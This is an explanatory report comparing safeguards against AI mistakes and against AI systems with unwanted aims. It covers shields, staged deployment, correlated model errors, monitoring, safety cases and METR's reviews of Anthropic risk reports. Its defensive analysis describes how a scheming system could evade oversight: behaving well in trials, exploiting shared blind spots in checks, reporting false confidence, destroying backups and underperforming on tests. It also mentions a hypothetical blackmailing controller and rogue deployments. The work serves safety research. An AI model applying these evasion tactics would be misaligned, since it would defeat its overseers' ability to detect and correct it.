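| City driving | 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers | Growing, but rides mostly replace human driving | Fewer people hurt, even as crashes involving driverless cars increase |
| Freeway driving | No comparable figure in Waymo's data | Cut back in November 2026 | Unknown; one flaw could affect many cars |
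| Software agents | Falling on tasks of a given length | More tasks, longer tasks and wider access | More, unless owners keep agents well within their abilities |
| Medical scans | Depends on both the system and the doctor | Grows as hospitals adopt the systems | Fewer if the system makes up for the errors doctors stop catching |
| Weapons and nuclear warning | No public measurements | Small, but each error could be enormous | More if AI gains authority that no machine had before |

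Driving differs from the other fields because the task changes little from year to year, people were already doing it badly, and the company and its regulators can count the crashes and withdraw the cars. Software agents have some of these advantages when they take over routine work, such as testing code before release, but not when companies use them for work that nobody did before or that nobody knows how to check.

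In nuclear warning, whether a stronger model improves safety depends mostly on what it replaces. If it replaces an older program that raises more false alarms, its lower error rate makes everyone safer. But if it takes over a decision that officers used to make with radar and their own judgement, it introduces a risk of AI error that no improvement in the model can fully remove. To make this change safer overall, the model would have to recognise false alarms better than the officers did, and too few false alarms have occurred to measure that.

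## Which safeguards help against which kind?

In DeepMind's safety plan, Shah and colleagues briefly recommend four remedies for AI mistakes: improving models so they make fewer mistakes at a given job, keeping AI out of situations with extreme stakes, using "shields" that verify the safety of a system's actions, and deploying systems in stages. They have unintentional errors in mind. If the system is trying to cause harm, some of these remedies still work and others fail.

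### Four remedies for mistakes

Greater ability would have helped the grid controller that burned out the worn line, but it would have made the blackmailing one more dangerous. The other three remedies do not directly strengthen a system with an unwanted aim.

Keeping AI out of extreme-stakes work helps in both cases, since a system with no connection to missiles can't launch them, either by mistake or in pursuit of a goal. A goal-directed system may look for access that nobody gave it, but people are more likely to hand the access over. CNAS (2026), a defence think tank in Washington, argues that the main limit on military AI so far has been ability, because models were not good enough to plan whole operations or run cyber campaigns by themselves. As they improve, the limit will be whether people trust them. Someone will then have to decide to keep models out of such work, which wasn't necessary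 when they were too weak to do it.

A shield is a separate program or device that can block an action before it takes effect. The automatic limit on orders that Knight Capital lacked would have been a very simple shield. On the grid, a shield might block any command that sends more current down a line than the line's rating allows. This would not have saved the worn line, because the shield would have used the same file as the controller, and the rating in that file was for a sound line. It would have been better to base the shield on a thermometer on the line.

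A shield could guard against the blackmailer by refusing any command that cuts off a whole city. The blackmailer might still cause a blackout with a series of commands that each look harmless, so the shield would have to check their combined effect. The controller would also have to be unable to tamper with the shield.

Staged deployment means giving a system a small job first and a larger one if all goes well. A fault that appears on one day in 100 has about a 60 per cent chance of showing up in a three-month trial, but a spring trial won't reveal a line that fails only in a heatwave. The blackmailer has good reason to behave well during the trial, because passing gives it control of more districts, so a clean trial is much weaker evidence about its aims than about its skill. The small first stage still limits what it can do, and a system that is impatient, or can't tell a trial from full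 service, may reveal its aims early.

### What an extra check adds

When one safeguard has gaps, the natural response is to add another. As the hospital's three systems showed, this achieves much less if the safeguards share a weakness. Engineers call the fraction of misses with a shared cause the beta factor, β. For *n* checks that each miss a fraction *p* of errors,

chance that all miss ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)^n

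The first term doesn't depend on *n*, so it sets a floor that more checks of the same kind cannot lower. If each check misses 1 per cent of errors, the formula gives these results:

| Share of misses with a common cause | Three checks together miss | Five checks together miss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 10 billion |
| 1 per cent | About 1 in 10,000 | About 1 in 10,000 |
| 10 per cent | About 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in 1,000 |
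| All | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |

If the checks share even 1% of their misses, two more checks add almost no protection. Replacing one of the three with a safeguard that fails for different reasons would help far more.

The formula also assumes that errors are no more likely on tasks where the checks would fail. Suppose a system handles a million tasks a year and makes a serious error on one in 1,000. Three independent checks would let through one error every 1,000 years on average. But a system trying to do harm can choose when to act. If it can recognise the tasks on which all three checks would fail, it will find about one a year, or about 1,000 a year if a tenth of the misses share a cause.

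That is the worst case, because few systems would know so much about the checks. A system that had to guess would take a large risk, since even the checks with the shared weakness would catch 999 attempts in 1,000. That risk might deter a calculating system, but it would not deter a confused one, which doesn't know it is doing anything wrong.

Anthropic's hacking exercises are a real example of a common cause. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), all four break-ins came from a faulty set-up in tests built by the same outside partner. The company's first search, of roughly 141,000 transcripts, missed some relevant ones, and so missed an incident from January until August. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found nothing else as serious. This second search was very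 thorough, but a reviewer from the same family of models may overlook some of what the original model overlooked.

### Do different models make the same errors?

If the hospital bought its second and third systems from other companies, its beta factor would fall only to the extent that the companies' models fail on different cases.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models choose the same answer when both are wrong. On one public leaderboard, they did so 60 per cent of the time. Models that picked at random among three wrong options would agree a third of the time. Agreement was higher between models with the same developer or architecture, and between more accurate models.

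*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, using a measure that corrects for the agreement expected from accuracy alone. Question difficulty explained little of this trend, and a preliminary analysis suggested that switching to a different architecture might not be enough to restore variety. The paper warns that the trend will coincide with people relying more on AI to check AI, as errors become harder for them to see.

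Some of the overlap may come from how multiple-choice tests work. One wrong answer is often closer to the truth than the others, and good models may tend to pick it when they are wrong. That would help explain the trend, but two systems at a hospital could still both choose the same plausible wrong dose.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) avoids the problem of wrong options by studying forecasts, which the models give as probabilities. It compared the errors of GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model on 568 questions. The correlations between pairs of models ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, where 0 means unrelated errors and 1 means errors that rise and fall together. They barely changed when the researchers removed questions whose answers might have leaked into the training data. Correlations between human forecasters are typically 0.1 to 0.3, although that range comes from earlier research on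 different questions.

If *k* forecasters are equally accurate and each pair's errors have correlation *r*, averaging their forecasts reduces the random error as much as averaging this number of independent ones would:

effective number = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)r)

With an *r* of 0.77, three models are worth about 1.2 independent forecasters, and adding more models can't raise that above 1.3. With an *r* of 0.2, three people are worth about 2.1, and a large crowd approaches 5.

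Newer models can be better checks even if their errors overlap more. Suppose that two older models each miss 10 per cent of errors, and that the second misses 30 per cent of whatever gets past the first. Together they miss 3 per cent. If two newer models each miss 2 per cent, and the second misses 60 per cent of whatever gets past the first, together they miss only 1.2 per cent. The danger is that an engineer who assumed the models' errors were independent would expect the newer pair to miss one error in 2,500, when it actually misses one in 83.

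None of this research covers the leading models of late 2026, so nobody knows whether the trend has continued. The safest response is to include at least one check that isn't a language model, like the separate set of sensors at NORAD.

### Safeguards one by one

Testing works best for finding errors that are common or easy to provoke. Testers could try the hospital's model on drug labels in dozens of unfamiliar formats before any patient depended on it. A good result is weaker evidence that a system has no unwanted aim, because the system may detect the test and behave differently during it.

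A system is calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Calibrated confidence can help people decide which outputs to check. Suppose a model misreads 20 scans in 1,000, and a doctor has time to recheck 100. If 15 of the errors are among the 100 scans on which the model was least sure, the doctor could catch those 15. If the model's confidence is unrelated to which scans it misread, those 100 will contain about two errors. Calibration alone isn't enough, since a model that reported 98 per cent confidence on every scan would be perfectly calibrated but wouldn't help the doctor choose which scans to recheck. A system that makes an error deliberately can also keep it from being rechecked by reporting high confidence.

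If people can reverse an action, they have time to discover it was a mistake. Jason Lemkin, for example, got his deleted database back. A system aiming to cause lasting damage would try to hide it or destroy the backups first, so the backups have to be somewhere the system can't reach.

Narrow permissions limit the damage a system can do, whatever its motives. An agent that can read a customer's records but not change them can't corrupt them through confusion or malice, although it could still leak them. The main drawback is that narrow permissions make the agent less useful, which is why owners keep granting more. Permissions also protect only if they match what people believe the agent can do, and in Anthropic's hacking exercises they didn't.

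Human approval is a weaker safeguard than it sounds, because reviewers become less attentive as errors become rarer and tend to accept what a machine suggests. A system with an unwanted aim makes this worse by choosing what to show them. Approval works best when reviewers have time, a separate source of information, and the freedom to refuse without having to justify the delay.

Alignment training tries to give a system the aims its developers intend. It might have prevented the blackmail, but it could not have saved the worn line, because that controller already had the aims the company intended. It could help with mistakes indirectly, by teaching a system to ask when unsure and admit when it has failed. But it may instead teach the system only to look well-behaved.

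Shah and colleagues therefore plan a second line of defence in case the training fails. They would treat the system as a company treats an employee it can't fully trust, with limits on what it can access and some monitoring of what it does. Monitoring also helps against honest errors if somebody responds in time. Most defences against an untrusted insider help against honest errors too, but many precautions against honest errors are designed on the assumption that nobody is looking for gaps in them.

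Interpretability research, which examines a model's internal activations, might expose a hidden aim or show that the model had represented a fact but not used it. It can't reveal a fact that the model never received.

Limits on capability can be narrow or general. Developers can try to suppress one dangerous skill, though Shah and colleagues report that developers have not yet managed to remove such a skill entirely, and that doing so may damage too many useful abilities. A model that can't design organisms will not produce mirror life on purpose or by accident, so a narrow limit can guard against both kinds of harm. Limiting a model's general ability makes it a less capable adversary but leaves it more likely to misunderstand its job.

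| Safeguard | Against a mistake | Against a system trying to cause harm | Usual weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better capabilities | Helps | Makes it more dangerous | People extend the system's authority too fast |
| No extreme-stakes uses | Helps a great deal | Helps, unless it can gain access | Pressure from rivals |
| Shields | Help if they use separate information | Help if it can't alter or get round them | Harm that no rule anticipated |
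| Staged deployment | Reveals frequent faults | Limits early damage, but may reassure falsely | Rare conditions and patient systems |
| Extra checks | Help if they fail for different reasons | Help if it can't predict their gaps | Common causes |
| Testing | Reveals errors that testers think to look for | Weak if it recognises the test | Tests unlike real use |
| Calibrated uncertainty | Directs attention to doubtful cases | Little help | Confidence that doesn't single out the errors |
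| Reversible actions | Help if someone notices in time | Help if it can't hide the damage or reach the backups | Some harm is final |
| Narrow permissions | Help | Help | Faulty set-up; owners who want more from the system |
| Human approval | Helps if reviewers know something the system doesn't | Weaker, since it chooses what they see | Inattention and deference |
| Monitoring | Helps if someone responds in time | Helps, as part of a second line of defence | Blind spots shared with the system |
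| Alignment training | Little direct help; can encourage honesty about errors | Removes the cause, if it works | Rewards the appearance of good aims |
| Interpretability | May reveal knowledge the system didn't use | May reveal a hidden aim | Uncertain readings |
| Limits on one skill | Prevent mistakes that need the skill | Remove one means of harm | Hard to do cleanly |
| Limits on general ability | Make mistakes more likely | Make it weaker | Commercial pressure |

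### Where the two aims conflict

Two measures in the table, better capabilities and limits on general ability, each reduce one danger and increase the other. Jha and colleagues think such conflicts extend well into everyday research. Their main example is hallucination, the tendency of language models to make up facts. Researchers who worry about misinformation want to reduce it, but those who worry about takeover may object that a model with a firmer grasp of the facts is more competent, and want specific countermeasures to go with the improvement.

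Their other example is situational awareness. A model that knows where it is and what it is connected to will make fewer mistakes like those that led Claude to attack real companies during an exercise. The same knowledge would help a misaligned model scheme, or underperform on purpose when it recognises a test.

One reply is that the aims rarely conflict in practice. Jha and colleagues partly agree. Filtering the training data can remove both bias and dangerous knowledge without making a model much less useful for ordinary tasks, and outside evaluators can look for both hidden sabotage and plain unreliability. But they warn that evaluations differ so much that officials may test for the wrong property, such as a model's ability to copy itself when the real concern is demographic bias. This is a sensible warning about how to spend a testing budget, but it doesn't show that either test makes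 the other danger worse.

The conflict is probably sharper with some methods than with others. A developer can reduce hallucination by giving a model more knowledge and better reasoning, which would also help a schemer, or by rewarding it for answering "I don't know", which changes a habit and adds very little ability. Giving the grid controller the maintenance records would have saved the worn line without making the blackmailer much more cunning, whereas training a controller to infer unstated facts about its surroundings would have helped both. Supplying a specific fact is the safer choice when that fact will prevent the mistake.

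Jha and colleagues propose two questions for experiments, which they leave untested:

1. How often do measures that reduce hallucination also increase abilities relevant to scheming?
2. Does better situational awareness go with a greater capacity to underperform on safety tests?

Researchers could test the first question by taking two copies of a model, applying the measure to one, and comparing both on hallucination and on tasks that require concealment. The second is harder to test because a model that is good at underperforming may hide that skill. Researchers could instead instruct both copies to underperform and see which one's deception is harder to detect. This would measure capacity, which is the subject of the question, but not whether either copy would underperform unprompted.

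### Safety scores that follow ability

The overlap between safety and ability also makes progress on safety hard to measure. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Richard Ren and colleagues scored dozens of language models on general capability, using standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, and checked how closely those scores correlated with the models' results on safety benchmarks. The correlation was very strong for several benchmarks, including TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat popular misconceptions. A company could therefore present ordinary gains in capability as progress on safety, a practice the paper calls safetywashing.

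Scores on tests of social bias correlated much less with capability, and on a test of knowledge useful for making weapons, more capable models looked more dangerous. Calibration scores rose with capability when they also rewarded correct answers, but not when they measured only how well confidence matched accuracy. Ren and colleagues recommended that safety researchers focus on properties that do not automatically improve with capability.

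This is good advice about where to spend safety money, but a benchmark whose scores rise with capability can still measure something that matters. If stronger models repeat fewer falsehoods, people who rely on them will suffer less from such mistakes. But the improvement isn't evidence about the model's aims, and it would probably have come without a safety team.

Later results suggest that the automatic improvement is uneven. Jha and colleagues note that OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, reasoning models released in 2025, had higher hallucination rates than the earlier GPT-4.5 on a test of facts about people. The Princeton study of agents found that reliability improved much less than accuracy. Cotra (2026) gives a further reason for doubt in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writing that it is hard to tell whether companies' training has simply taught models to game the alignment benchmarks.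 A better score might then mean that a model is more capable, has better aims or has learned what the test rewards.

### Arguing that a model can't do the harm

Even if nobody can be sure of a model's aims, a company can still argue that the model is unable to cause the harm in question. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe, and Shah and colleagues describe two kinds. An inability case relies on tests showing that the model lacks the dangerous capability. The other kind accepts that the model has the capability and relies on protections that testers have tried hard to defeat.

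Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) first claims, in its chapter on misalignment, that the company's models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", broadly the ability to do harm without anyone noticing. It then argues that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably prevent much of the harm if such misalignment existed. The report acknowledges that the models' covert abilities may be stronger than Anthropic believes, and that the models may recognise tests more often than it believes. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the personal blog ai.rud.is, the company raised its rating of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low".

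METR published an assessment of that chapter in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm as of July was indeed low. But they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and much less to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They considered the report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment, and they were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if one arose. Their review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but made no redactions.

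The reviewers therefore relied mainly on the model's limited capability, the one argument that is bound to eventually fail, because it weakens with each more capable model. Alignment training or narrow permissions might keep working as models improve. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), which covered an earlier report on Claude Opus 4, already included limited capability in the case for low risk.

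An inability case also needs tests that the model fails, and evaluators are running short of them. In June 2026, METR (2026) gave Claude Mythos 5 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model completed some that no public model had managed, and METR could not set an upper limit on its abilities from the results. METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. It based this partly on the trend in earlier models and on information Anthropic supplied. By November, Kinniment and colleagues were reporting that such capabilities had become harder to measure.

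The margin also seems to be narrowing. In a June progress report, METR (2026) concluded that AI agents inside the leading companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", meaning copies running outside the company's control. An inability case then has to show that the agents could not keep such a deployment going or make it large. METR had much more access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed an early warning threshold.

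In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's previous report did not adequately support its claim of very low risk from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. METR agreed that the risk was low, but little of that agreement came from confidence in the safeguards.

A model's limited ability doesn't protect against mistakes, because people can still give it work beyond its abilities. METR noticed that Mythos 5 occasionally misread nuanced instructions in difficult tasks and chose poor measures of success in an open-ended research task. Someone worried about takeover may find this mildly reassuring, because a system that loses track of a hard project would have trouble running a secret one. But it should concern a company that wants to hand its research to the model.

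It is also unclear what companies will do when they can no longer argue that their models are unable to cause a catastrophe. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays a complaint by Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, that the third version of the company's safety policy dropped its commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it could not give enough assurance about risk. Dario Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility. Cotra thinks companies' claims are currently too vague for outsiders to verify or disprove, and wants companies to publish far more of the underlying evidence. That would help with inability cases in particular, because other researchers could judge whether a model failed because of a real limit or a badly chosen test.

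### What company frameworks and European rules cover

The companies' own frameworks mostly address dangerous ability. Under its Frontier Safety Framework, as Shah and colleagues describe it, DeepMind tests whether a model can cause severe harm and adds protections if it can. Anthropic's August report covers misalignment, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. An unreliable model would be less likely to show dangerous ability in tests than a reliable one, so these frameworks would not stop a company from selling an unreliable model to a hospital.

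Dividing the work this way is defensible. A developer can find out before release what a model knows about pathogens, but the danger from the model's mistakes depends on what customers connect it to. A hospital is better placed than the developer to test the model on the hospital's own drug labels. But this division leaves customers to find errors that every copy of the model may share. A developer can also refuse some uses outright, as Anthropic did with fully autonomous weapons.

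The European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI goes further. It requires signatories with the most advanced models to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The code also lists unreliable performance and a tendency to hallucinate as model properties that can contribute to a large-scale risk. A catastrophic mistake is not one of the four risks, but a signatory that follows the code carefully should at least consider how one might happen.

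The AI Act, the law behind the code, deals with mistakes more directly in its rules for high-risk uses such as running critical infrastructure. These rules require accuracy, robustness and human oversight, and list backup systems as one way to achieve robustness. Jha and colleagues point out that the Act's discussion of audits does not distinguish between different meanings of alignment, so an official has little guidance on whether to look for demographic bias or for a model's ability to copy itself. The Act also exempts systems used only for military purposes, and most of the settings where a single mistake could start a war are military.
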